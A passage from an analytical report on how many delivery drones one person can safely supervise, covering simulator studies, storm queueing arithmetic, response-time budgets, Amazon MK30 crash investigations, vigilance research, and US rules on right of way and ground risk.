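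Wing's involvement is a smaller problem. NASA paid for the work, according to Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*, but Wing supplied the supervisors, the simulator and the building, and its staff triggered the simulated encounters. The researchers could not have tested trained supervisors on the real display without the company's help. But Wing would benefit from a higher approved ratio of drones to supervisors, and the supervisors presumably knew which result their employer would prefer. That could affect how they rated their own workload, though their heart-rate readings would be harder to influence.

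The researchers planned this study as the first of two phases. The second was meant to vary conditions they expected to make the job harder, such as the size of the area, the density of the drones and the variety of the terrain. Oregon State does not seem to have published any results from it. Those results would be more useful to a regulator than another trial with more drones, especially if the phase also included failed motors, lost links and a storm.

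### Other tests of one person with many drones

The evidence for the older theory is not strong either. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, reviewed it in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), from its A26 project. The review covers about 100 papers, mostly experiments in which people supervised two to 20 vehicles in a simulator. Few participants had a drone pilot's certificate, and most simulators did not reproduce how real aircraft fly. Many experiments relied on participants' opinions of their own workload, and very few counted collisions or airspace violations. The reviewers found no field study in which people flew missions like those that companies have in mind.

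A26 used computer models to examine two jobs: one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones, and one person supervising up to 11 drones that light controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery job, it listed 38 unexpected events and ten distractions. The basic delivery case assumed predictable weather and reliable communications, so a storm or a network failure would make the supervisor's job harder than in that case.

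The A26 team originally planned to check its models against people in a simulator (FAA, 2021), but in September 2021 it removed that stage and expanded the modelling instead. Adams, who led A26, later drew on its results when she and her colleagues set r at 0.5 for the Wing study, and their predictions were 50 to 60 points too high. A26's models may have similar errors, and ASSURE concluded that the FAA would need more answers before it could write substantial rules.

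A later simulator study by Adams's group shows that the number of drones alone is a poor guide to how hard they are to supervise. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, published in October 2025, describes certified pilots who each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. They coped even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially two that arrived at the same time from distant places. Wing's supervisors had faced two aircraft while supervising an average of 76 drones and stayed well below overload. The firefighting pilots had to change a flight path themselves while listening for radio instructions, whereas Wing's drones avoid other aircraft on their own.

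The strongest claim that one person can supervise a large fleet comes from trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" in its first paragraph. It studied a November 2021 exercise at an army training site built to resemble a town, where a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small drones and ground robots. The commander could order the swarm to watch a building, for example, and the software would choose nearby robots with suitable cameras and replace drones whose batteries were running low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who calls a play and makes small adjustments to it.

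Only two trained commanders took part. The researchers estimated their workload from sensors, much as they later did at Wing, and 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates were in the overload range. These periods lasted a few minutes each, and the commanders still completed their missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots by giving orders to groups. But the missions took place in a town where nobody lived, and success meant completing them, so a commander could lose a few robots, most of which cost between $750 and $3,900, and still succeed. Over an inhabited suburb, a few minutes of overload could cover most of a delivery drone's trip to its customer.

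The lowest figure, five to ten drones, comes from a study of building inspection. Xu and colleagues built FleetScape, a headset display that shows buildings and drones as a miniature model on a virtual table, and asked six professional drone pilots to inspect simulated buildings with up to 15 drones. The pilots could take manual control of one drone while the rest flew autonomously. They kept track of the whole fleet when it had five to ten drones. With more, they stopped trying to and reacted to alerts instead.

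This is less at odds with the Wing study than it appears from the numbers, because the two jobs were different. The inspection pilots had to know what each drone had finished and what it would do next, so they did the job less well when they lost track of some drones. Wing's supervisors spent most of their time looking at other aircraft and did not need to know which customer each drone was visiting. The limit may be about ten drones if a regulator wants the supervisor to understand what every drone is doing, but it could be far higher if the supervisor only needs to be able to pause launches when a storm is coming.

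The display also affects the result. In an early version of FleetScape, when a pilot selected a drone, the model zoomed in and followed it. The pilots got to the drone faster but lost their sense of the wider mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. A company that changes its supervisors' display should therefore repeat its tests, even if the drones are the same.

Sudden changes in the number of drones can cause problems too. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Their accuracy stayed about the same when the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next. When it changed by eight or more, they tended to do worse after an increase and better after a decrease. Several said large increases made them feel stressed or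 panicked.

The task was artificial, since software would notice a missing drone immediately, and the participants were members of the public. Still, a supervisor with 16 drones who takes over a sick colleague's 16 suddenly has 32. Most tests of how many drones one person can supervise would not cover this, because they keep the fleet size constant. The researchers suggest that designers could deliberately use large changes to "shock" a person out of the strain left over from an earlier busy period. Using an increase this way seems unwise over a town, given its effect on accuracy.

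Adams was a leading researcher on A26, the DARPA trials, the Wing study and the wildfire study. Her group has more experience with these tests than almost any other, but a regulator should want another team to repeat the Wing result with a different company's drones.

### Eighty drones and one storm

A simple queueing model shows why a high ratio of drones to supervisors can seem safe for months and then fail in an afternoon. Suppose a supervisor has 80 drones in the air, each needs help once in 100 flight hours on average, and each call takes her three minutes. She gets 0.8 calls an hour, or one every 75 minutes, so she is busy for 2.4 minutes an hour, or 4 percent of the time. About one call in 25 comes while she is handling another, and it waits for about a minute and a half.

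By this measure, she could supervise many more drones. With 1,000 in the air, she would be busy half of the time and the average wait would be a minute and a half. The number of calls per drone matters just as much. If a software update made calls ten times as common, it would add as much work as another 720 drones, but the supervision ratio would stay the same.

These calculations assume that the calls are independent. If they were, and she worked 15-hour days, she would get four or more calls in the same ten-minute period about once every two and a half years. But a storm could make all 80 drones call at once. At three minutes each, the calls would take her four hours, while a delivery flight lasts only about ten minutes. She could finish helping three drones in that time, and the other 77 would have to rely on their contingency behaviours without her help. To help every drone individually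 within ten minutes, the company would need 27 supervisors, or about one for every three drones.

A person supervising several drones might not be able to follow what is happening. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search missions to students who were studying drone software but were not trained supervisors. The drones in the recordings displayed explanations of their actions. When several events happened at the same time, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check them all. The designers then changed the display so that drones gave full explanations only for uncertain decisions. This should work well on an ordinary day, but in a storm many drones could give full explanations at once.

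An area-wide command, such as those Wing's supervisors have, makes the storm much easier to handle. The table assumes that every decision takes three minutes, including the decision to land the whole fleet.

| What happens | Decisions | Supervisor's time | Wait before the last decision starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 drones need individual help | 80 | 4 hours | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| One command lands all 80 | 1 | 3 minutes | None |
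| One command lands all 80, and four then need individual help | 5 | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |

The third row is probably the most realistic. If 80 drones come down across a suburb, a few may end up in a road or on a roof. Somebody has to call the police about a drone in the road, and the fourth drone on the list waits 12 minutes. A company that wants to justify a high ratio of drones to supervisors should therefore measure how many drones still need a person after the supervisor has given the area command.

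The earlier a supervisor pauses launches before a storm, the fewer drones are in the air when it arrives. With 80 drones making ten-minute flights, about eight take off every minute. If she pauses launches ten minutes before the storm, all of them can land normally in time. If she waits until five minutes before, about 40 will still be flying when it hits, and each further minute of delay adds about eight. In the first session of the Wing study, half of the supervisors apparently still had not paused launches more than five minutes after the weather report changed.

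## When a flight needs a person, and whether the person can act in time

A supervisor who sees a storm ten minutes away can protect her drones by pausing launches. Most other emergencies give less warning, and in some the drone hits the ground before she could finish reading an alert. How much she can help depends on what has gone wrong and how soon somebody notices.

### Six events that may call for a person

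| Event | Who or what usually notices first | Time to act | Most useful command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crewed aircraft nearby | The drone's receiver and the supervisor's map, if the aircraft broadcasts its position; otherwise a camera, microphone or radar, or nobody | About a minute if it broadcasts, perhaps 12 seconds if it does not | Descend or hold |
| A change in the weather | A weather station, or a person looking at the sky | Minutes | Pause launches |
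| A lost link | Software at both ends | None for that drone | None can reach it; pause launches if other links are failing |
| A sensor or navigation fault | The drone, if another of its sensors disagrees | From nothing to a few minutes | Land or open the parachute |
| An unmapped obstacle | The drone's camera, or a person on the ground | Seconds | Stop, then close the area to other drones |
| People under the descent | The drone's camera, or someone in the garden | As long as the drone can hover | Hold or cancel the delivery |

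These times are rough estimates. The figures for crewed aircraft start from a drone operator's statement, in the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), that its drones can detect a broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. Suppose a helicopter and a drone are three miles apart and flying straight at each other, the helicopter at 60 metres per second and the drone at 25. They would meet in about 57 seconds. If the helicopter broadcasts nothing and a camera first detects it a kilometre away, they would meet about 12 seconds after detection.

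When a supervisor loses the link to a drone, she can't intervene in its flight, but she still has to find out why the link was lost. A drone that has flown behind a tower may look the same on her screen as one that has hit it.

The most dangerous sensor faults are the ones the drone cannot detect. If its altitude reading is wrong, the supervisor's display will show the same wrong altitude, and nothing will seem wrong until the drone behaves strangely. A second sensor of a different kind could reveal the error at once.

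People in a garden are best placed to see cables above it or children under a drone, but they usually have no way to control the drone. A company could add a hold button to the customer's app that makes the drone hover. Some customers would press it for fun, so the app would have to limit how long the drone waits, but a short hover does little harm.

### An 11-second budget

Suppose a drone is cruising at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour) when its camera detects something ahead and it prompts the supervisor for a decision.

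| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The alert appears and she notices it | 2 seconds | 50 metres |
| She works out what is happening | 5 seconds | 125 metres |
| She chooses a command and enters it | 3 seconds | 75 metres |
| The command reaches the drone | 1 second | 25 metres |
| **Total** | **11 seconds** | **275 metres** |

If the drone then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it travels another 104 metres before stopping, so the camera would have to detect the obstacle about 380 metres away. A drone that reacts by itself in half a second needs only 117 metres.

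The times in the table are illustrative and describe the best case for the supervisor, in which she is at her desk, no other drone needs her and she understands the alert at first glance. In the first session of the Wing simulator study, half of the supervisors apparently took more than five minutes to act on a new weather report.

A falling drone leaves even less time. Ignoring air resistance, the time to fall from a height h is

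t = √(2h ÷ g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 60 metres, or about 200 feet, the fall takes 3.5 seconds, and the supervisor would still be working out what the alert meant. For an 11-second response to be quick enough, the drone would have to start falling from more than 1,900 feet, several times higher than delivery drones fly. A parachute therefore has to open automatically, although a manual button is still useful if the drone is flying badly but has not started to fall.

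People can do more when the drone is hovering. If it waits above a garden for 30 seconds, an 11-second response leaves 19 seconds. A company could use that time to have a supervisor check a picture of every drop point, and have the drone abandon the delivery if she does not answer. At 15 seconds a picture, the illustrative service of 2,000 flights a day would need a little over eight hours of her time. At $30 an hour, that would cost about 13 cents a flight. She could spot a child or a low cable if the picture was sharp enough, but Wing's images are deliberately coarse and might not be.

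### Amazon's MK30 accidents, 2024 to 2026

Most of the public evidence on delivery accidents concerns Amazon's MK30, a six-propeller drone that weighs about 80 pounds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has published findings on accidents in Oregon and Arizona. Information about later accidents comes mainly from Amazon, witnesses and the FAA.

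Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. The drones used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of the NTSB documents, reports that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Because of faulty readings, the software registered a landing and shut off the propellers. The drones were more than 200 feet up at the time, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from the update.

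Amazon's previous drone model had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Three people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that a backup sensor like this might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. Either way, software should not be able to stop the motors based on only one kind of sensor that can give false readings in rain.

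Amazon later paused all commercial drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona while it changed the software. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. The same article reports that two MK30s had collided in another test a few months earlier, and that Amazon expects such incidents in testing. The Oregon crashes arguably count partly in the company's favour, because the fault appeared at a test site instead of over a suburb.

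Contingency behaviours need the same kind of testing. In Pendleton in February 2025, Amazon tested how an MK30 would make a contingency landing while climbing away from a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as obstacles. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30 but hurt nobody, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

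#### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones making commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. The details come from *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025), an independent website's copy of the investigators' factual report. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they scanned at about 6:58 and saw nothing in the way. A mobile crane had been on a building site 1.25 miles away since 5:30, but its crew raised it only after the scan, between 7:30 and 8:00.

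A drone took off at 9:47 on a route about 200 feet above the ground. Its data stopped 99 seconds later, when it was about 150 feet from a crane. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was looking into it when a second drone hit. A battery caught fire on the ground, but nobody was injured.

The crane had been up for almost two hours, so a person reviewing each flight could have stopped both drones, but only if somebody had told her about the crane. A supervisor had a better chance of saving the second drone. If it was on the same route and more than about 15 seconds behind the first, an 11-second response would have left time to stop it. But the supervisor would have seen only that a drone had gone silent, and would have had to suspect a collision without knowing about the crane. Software could protect later drones more reliably by closing the area around any unexplained loss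 until somebody had checked it.

Amazon briefly halted its flights. According to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, the company said it was confident there was no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had introduced more thorough visual inspections to look for cranes. These inspections should help, although a mobile crane can go up half an hour after an inspection. A drone that flies into a stationary crane in clear weather also seems to need better sensors.

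#### Cables and a building

An Amazon MK30 drone clipped a thin internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, just after a delivery. Amazon said this triggered an automatic contingency landing, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided not to, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

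A few months later another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, and fell to the ground with its propellers still turning. Nobody was hurt. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports that Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time. Amazon was still investigating the cause, so it is too early to judge who could have prevented the crash.

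On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone made a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then climbed into a fibre-optic line above the garden. The customer, Jim Brennan, had gone behind the house to film it. He told WXYZ (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*) that he realised the drone was under a wire and was going to rise into it. The drone lost a propeller, flew erratically and came down next door, pinned between a garage roof and an electrical cable.

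Brennan recognised the danger before the drone hit the line but could do nothing about it. The head of Airspace Link, a company that helps coordinate drone traffic, says the drone had a human monitor. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, he attributes such accidents to places that "aren't mapped well enough" and recommends more detection equipment on the drones. Amazon says the MK30 can already navigate around clotheslines and other obstacles that satellite images miss.

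The NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate when Mint published *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both the FAA and the NTSB as investigating. The judgements about Huntington Woods in the table below are provisional until the agencies publish their findings.

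| Accident | Could a reviewer have prevented it? | Could a supervisor? | Could a fleet-wide limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | No, unless they knew the update made rain dangerous | No, there were only 3.5 seconds | Yes, by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before the motors stop |
| Tolleson, first drone | Only with news of the crane | Probably not | Perhaps, with more frequent scans |
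| Tolleson, second drone | Only with news of the crane | Possibly, by stopping it after the first went silent | Probably, by closing the area automatically |
| Waco | Only with a clear picture of the cable | Probably not | Yes, if the map showed the cable |
| Richardson | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huntington Woods | Possibly, with a recent picture of the garden | Possibly, with a camera check before the climb | Possibly, by refusing gardens with overhead lines |

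Fleet-wide limits do best in this table, but the comparison favors them because it is made in hindsight. People can only write rules for hazards they have thought of, and they often think of a hazard only after an accident. Brennan's house is now on a list of addresses that get no drone deliveries, but the listing protects only that garden. The cable strikes in Waco and Michigan, a year apart, suggest that Amazon needed a rule that applied everywhere it delivers. Such a rule could require the drone to check for lines above it before climbing, or to climb only through air it had just descended through safely.

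#### Wing and Zipline

Investigators do not seem to have published comparable findings on Wing or Zipline accidents over towns. This is only weak evidence that their drones are safer, because the NTSB does not investigate every accident.

Zipline's 55-pound delivery drone opens a parachute as a contingency behaviour when something goes wrong, and did so twice over Texas in six weeks, according to DroneXL. A supervisor might have had time to open the parachute manually if the drone was still flying, but not if it was already falling from 300 feet, where it hovers to make deliveries. Without knowing the causes, nobody outside the company can tell whether a reviewer or a limit would have stopped those drones from taking off.

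In September 2022, the Guardian reported that a Wing drone had landed on power lines in Logan, near Brisbane, Australia, and that about 2,000 customers had lost electricity. A supervisor who can only order a drone in flight to land immediately could not have steered it away from the lines. A map that marked the lines as a bad place for an emergency landing might have helped.

### Why people miss rare events

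Even when there is enough time, people are poor at noticing rare events. Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals during long watches. In the experiment he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, one each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

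A delivery supervisor might wait days for a serious event, and people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When one display in 100 did, they missed 30 percent. A supervisor who checks 2,000 gardens a day and finds a hazard in two of them would be in a similar position.

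Some of these misses are only hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people did much better when they could take back their last response. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that some kinds of rare target were still hard to spot. This is a reason to give supervisors commands they can take back, which is true of a hold but not of an emergency landing.

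Reliable automation makes people less watchful. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software looked after the engine gauges. Participants had to notice when the software failed to deal with a fault. They caught 82 percent of these failures when the software's reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. People who only watched the gauges did not show this drop, so the effect seems to come from having other work to do, as a supervisor does when she has weather reports and messages to read.

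People also rely on alerts to tell them when to look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared students who had an automated aid for a simulated flight with students who had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

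Students are not trained supervisors, but Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate either problem.

False alarms can teach a supervisor to ignore the system. Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a problem that needs a person, and a detector catches 99 percent of these but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of normal flights. The chance that an alarm is real is

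(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01.

At 2,000 flights a day, the operator would get about 20 false alarms a day and one real alarm every five days. After a few weeks, she could reasonably start dismissing each alarm at a glance, but this would sometimes be disastrous.

### Keeping a supervisor alert

The simplest countermeasure is a shorter watch. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their early performance. A company could rotate supervisors between the fleet display and other work, although each handover could cause a misunderstanding.

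Companies can also simulate rare events so that supervisors see them more often. Airport security systems do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved people's performance when targets became rare again. A drone company could show a supervisor a simulated drone drifting off its route and tell her afterwards how she did. The exercise should stop in bad weather, when a simulated emergency could distract her from a real one.

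Training that includes automation failures also helps. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully later, though some still followed wrong advice. A supervisor should therefore practise with false altitudes and missing alerts, as well as with emergencies that the system reports correctly.

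Giving people part of the job back can restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes midway through a session, and found they caught more failures after the software resumed. Delivery supervisors can't take over the flying this way, but they could judge whether the weather is good enough to fly before seeing the software's answer.

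These experiments mostly used laboratory tasks lasting an hour or two. Nobody seems to have tested the countermeasures on delivery supervisors over months of routine shifts, which is when they would matter. It is safer to assume the countermeasures help a supervisor only somewhat, and to design the service to stay safe when she misses something.

### How often supervisors intervene

Neither delivery companies nor the FAA appear to publish how often supervisors intervene per flight. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether supervisors save one flight in 1,000 or one in a million, although the argument for keeping them depends on that rate.

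Accident counts are a poor substitute. Amazon says it now makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day and has made hundreds of thousands this year. If the total is 300,000, the two 2026 crashes over towns described above amount to one per 150,000 deliveries. The true rate could be higher, because not every crash reaches the news. Unnamed sources told WXYZ that the Huntington Woods crash was not the first in Michigan. Amazon denies this.

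Official reports would not show how often supervisors usefully intervene. The FAA told WXYZ that an operator must file a report when somebody is seriously hurt or when damage to anything but the drone exceeds $500, so the reports would leave out a case where a supervisor holds a drone while a helicopter passes.

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person took over or the software gave up control. Critics pointed out that the figures were hard to compare because companies tested on different roads and counted takeovers differently. Drone companies could avoid some of these problems by reporting every intervention with its cause, the time from alert to command, and what the software would have done without it. A low intervention rate could still mean either that the software is excellent or that the supervisor has stopped looking. Companies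 could help tell these apart by planting test events and checking whether the supervisor responds.

### Flying the drone by hand

Critics of the proposed Part 108 want people to keep manual control as a fallback, but the rule would allow only simple commands. Their best argument is that contingency behaviours cover only the failures designers expected, while a pilot with a camera view might steer a failing drone away from a school roof or around a cable. Police pilots who use Skydio's drones can already take control of one with a click.

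Supporters of simple commands can reply that a drone in trouble is the worst one to fly by hand. If the picture takes half a second to reach the pilot and her correction takes another half second to reach the drone, a gust pushing the drone sideways at three metres per second will move it three metres, not counting her reaction time. On-board software can correct the drift many times a second. The pilot would also need regular practice, and a supervisor of reliable drones would get very little outside a simulator.

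The accidents offer little evidence that manual control would have helped. At Pendleton, the propellers had stopped, so a pilot could not have controlled the drone. After the drone in Michigan lost a propeller, a pilot would have had to take over within seconds and keep a damaged aircraft stable beside a house. A "hold" command before the drone hit the line would have been enough if somebody had been watching. The second drone at Tolleson also needed only a command to stop.

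Human pilots can also make bad decisions. Near New York, a drone pilot deliberately flew his drone out of sight, 2.5 miles away, and hit an Army helicopter. He knew helicopters used the area but did not know that a temporary restriction banned drones there, according to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*. An up-to-date geofence could have prevented the flight, regardless of who was flying.

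For parcel delivery, then, the FAA has the better case, provided supervisors can do more than order a drone to land. They should at least be able to stop it, change its height and move it a short distance sideways while software keeps it stable. Manual control is easier to defend for police work and inspections, where a pilot is often already watching one drone closely. A blanket ban on manual control could disqualify equipment that those pilots use well.

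### Which aircraft should give way

The other dispute over Part 108 is about collisions in the air. Today, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. Outside certain areas, the proposed rule would give drones right of way over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. These include helicopters, gliders, crop dusters and balloons, all of which can fly at the heights drones use.

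The proposal relies heavily on ADS-B broadcasts. Drone companies told the GAO that ADS-B is the most effective way to detect aircraft that use it, and most of the more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers the FAA had approved by December 2025 rely on it. But some aircraft have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and police or military aircraft may have permission to switch theirs off. Hills can block the signal at low altitude, and someone could jam or fake the satellite signals it depends on. Transportation Department officials told the GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

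The alternatives to ADS-B also have weaknesses. People the GAO interviewed said that cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Combining ADS-B with one of these would detect more aircraft, and general aviation groups told the GAO it would be the safest approach. A drone operator objected that extra sensors make a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something. The GAO did not test the equipment and interviewed only about two dozen organisations, so its report is more useful for understanding the disagreements than for estimating how often each sensor fails.

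The GAO notes that these technologies generally leave the operator to steer the drone away, unless the drone has software that does so. A supervisor can do this with a minute's notice of a helicopter that broadcasts its position. But if the helicopter isn't broadcasting and she gets only 12 seconds' notice, an 11-second response leaves about one second, which is too little for the drone to get out of the way.

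A helicopter pilot who had to give way would face a similar problem. The FAA's advice to pilots on avoiding collisions allows 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. At the closing speed used above, the pilot would have to spot the drone from just over a kilometre away. At that distance, a drone with a five-foot wingspan looks about a sixth as wide as the full moon. Instruments would offer little help, because the FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B, fearing they would saturate the frequencies. Drones do broadcast a separate identification signal, Remote ID, but it wasn't designed for avoiding collisions, and one study cited by the GAO found that its range varies greatly.

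Balloons are the hardest case for the proposal to give drones right of way. In 2018 a drone hit a balloon carrying sightseers in Idaho. The balloon's pilot saw the drone shortly beforehand but had "no opportunity or ability" to avoid it, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. Right of way for drones would not prevent the same accident, because a balloon can't steer.

Supporters of the change answer that crewed aircraft can keep their priority by broadcasting their position. The FAA plans to allow them to do this with a cheap portable device that needs no power from the aircraft. This is the strongest part of the supporters' case, since a signal that travels miles gives everyone more time than any camera would. However, tests in 2024 found that a portable device's signal could weaken depending on the aircraft's structure and on where and how the pilot mounted the device.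 A pilot might believe she had right of way while nearby drones received nothing. The FAA seems aware of this danger, because *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), its notice reopening the comment period, asks whether such devices can alert users to a failure.

The roughly 3,100 comments described in the notice were divided. Many commenters supported wider use of broadcasting, and some of them wanted it required at low altitude. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots. A smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost of fitting into the airspace, and others warned that rules that vary by area would confuse everyone. Some on the other side objected that the sensors drones would need in the busiest areas are expensive and unproven.

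CSIS proposes a better dividing line than population density. It would require drones to have an independent way of detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position wherever they are reasonably likely to meet one, and would encourage more crewed aircraft to broadcast. A delivery company might then need extra sensors near a hospital helipad or a crop duster's fields but not over a quiet suburb. The rule would require a map of where silent aircraft fly, which is difficult to make because they don't broadcast. But even a map with errors would estimate where those aircraft are, which population density does not measure.

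In the longer term, the FAA wants every aircraft, including drones, to share its position electronically. It expects the first parts of such a system around 2035. The GAO found that the agency had not defined roles for this work or set any technical milestones for drones after 2026. FAA officials blamed limited resources, which they had spent on the BVLOS rule and waivers. The GAO's only recommendation was that the FAA set roles, costs and milestones for the work, and the Transportation Department agreed.

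## What regulators require for flights over people

People on the ground can't get out of the way of a falling drone, and most wouldn't see it coming. Regulators protect them by limiting where drones fly, how often they may crash and how badly a crash could injure someone. These limits are easier to compare after working out the ground risk they are meant to reduce.

### The arithmetic of ground risk

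A basic estimate of ground risk multiplies four quantities:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per square metre × area a crash sweeps × chance that a strike kills

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.002 per square metre, and each crash sweeps 8 square metres. The first three quantities give the number of people it hits:

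0.0001 × 0.002 × 8 = 0.0000016 per flight hour

That is 1.6 strikes per million flight hours, based on illustrative inputs and assuming everybody is outdoors. If nine in ten people are under a roof that the drone can't break through, the figure falls to 0.16. The illustrative service of 2,000 ten-minute flights a day would fly about 122,000 hours and have 12 crashes a year. It would hit somebody about once in five years with everybody outdoors, or once in 50 years with nine in ten under shelter.

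Engineers use the term "critical area" for the area a crashing drone sweeps. *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), includes a mathematical model of the angle at which a drone hits the ground, which strongly affects the size of this area. If a standing person is 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres tall, a drone about 1.5 metres across that falls straight down has a critical area of about 3.5 square metres. If it comes down at 40 degrees, it also sweeps the ground in front of it, and the area grows to about 8 square metres, not counting any slide after impact.

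A supervisor mainly affects the first quantity, by preventing crashes. A parachute affects the last, because the drone still falls but lands more gently. A smaller drone sweeps a smaller area and hits with less force. The table compares these options, assuming that everyone is outdoors and that half of the original drone's strikes are fatal.

| Change | Strikes per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
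|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| A supervisor prevents half of the crashes | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A smaller drone sweeps 4 square metres, and a quarter of its strikes kill | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| A parachute opens in 95 percent of crashes, and then one strike in 20 kills | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| The parachute and the supervisor together | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The supervisor would have to prevent about six out of seven crashes to save as many lives as the parachute does. Even assuming she could prevent half is optimistic, because in several of the Amazon accidents she would have had no time to act or no way to know about the danger.

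The last row also assumes that the parachute and the supervisor work independently, which they probably wouldn't. When a drone loses power 30 feet above a garden, neither has enough time to help. If the parachute would have opened in every crash she prevents, she reduces the remaining deaths by about a third instead of half.

She could do more by choosing where a failing drone comes down. Landing it in a park with 200 people per square kilometre would be ten times safer than landing it in a suburb with 2,000. But she would need a command to send it there, and Wing's supervisors can only make a drone land where it is.

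Supervision is also an expensive way to reduce ground risk. It would cost the illustrative service $0.45 to $1.35 a flight, or $330,000 to $990,000 a year. If supervisors halved the crash rate, they would prevent about one strike in ten years, so preventing each strike would cost between $3.4 million and $10 million. If nine in ten people were under shelter, it would cost ten times as much. This calculation leaves out collisions with helicopters, which could kill several people at once. Preventing those may be a better reason to employ a supervisor.

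### Part 107: how badly a drone may hurt someone

Part 107, the US regulation for drones under 55 pounds, has four categories for flights over people. The FAA based the first three on its assessment of injury risk. It added the fourth, for drones with an airworthiness certificate, after public comments. The current eCFR text sets the following limits.

| Category | Limit on the drone | Limit on the flight |
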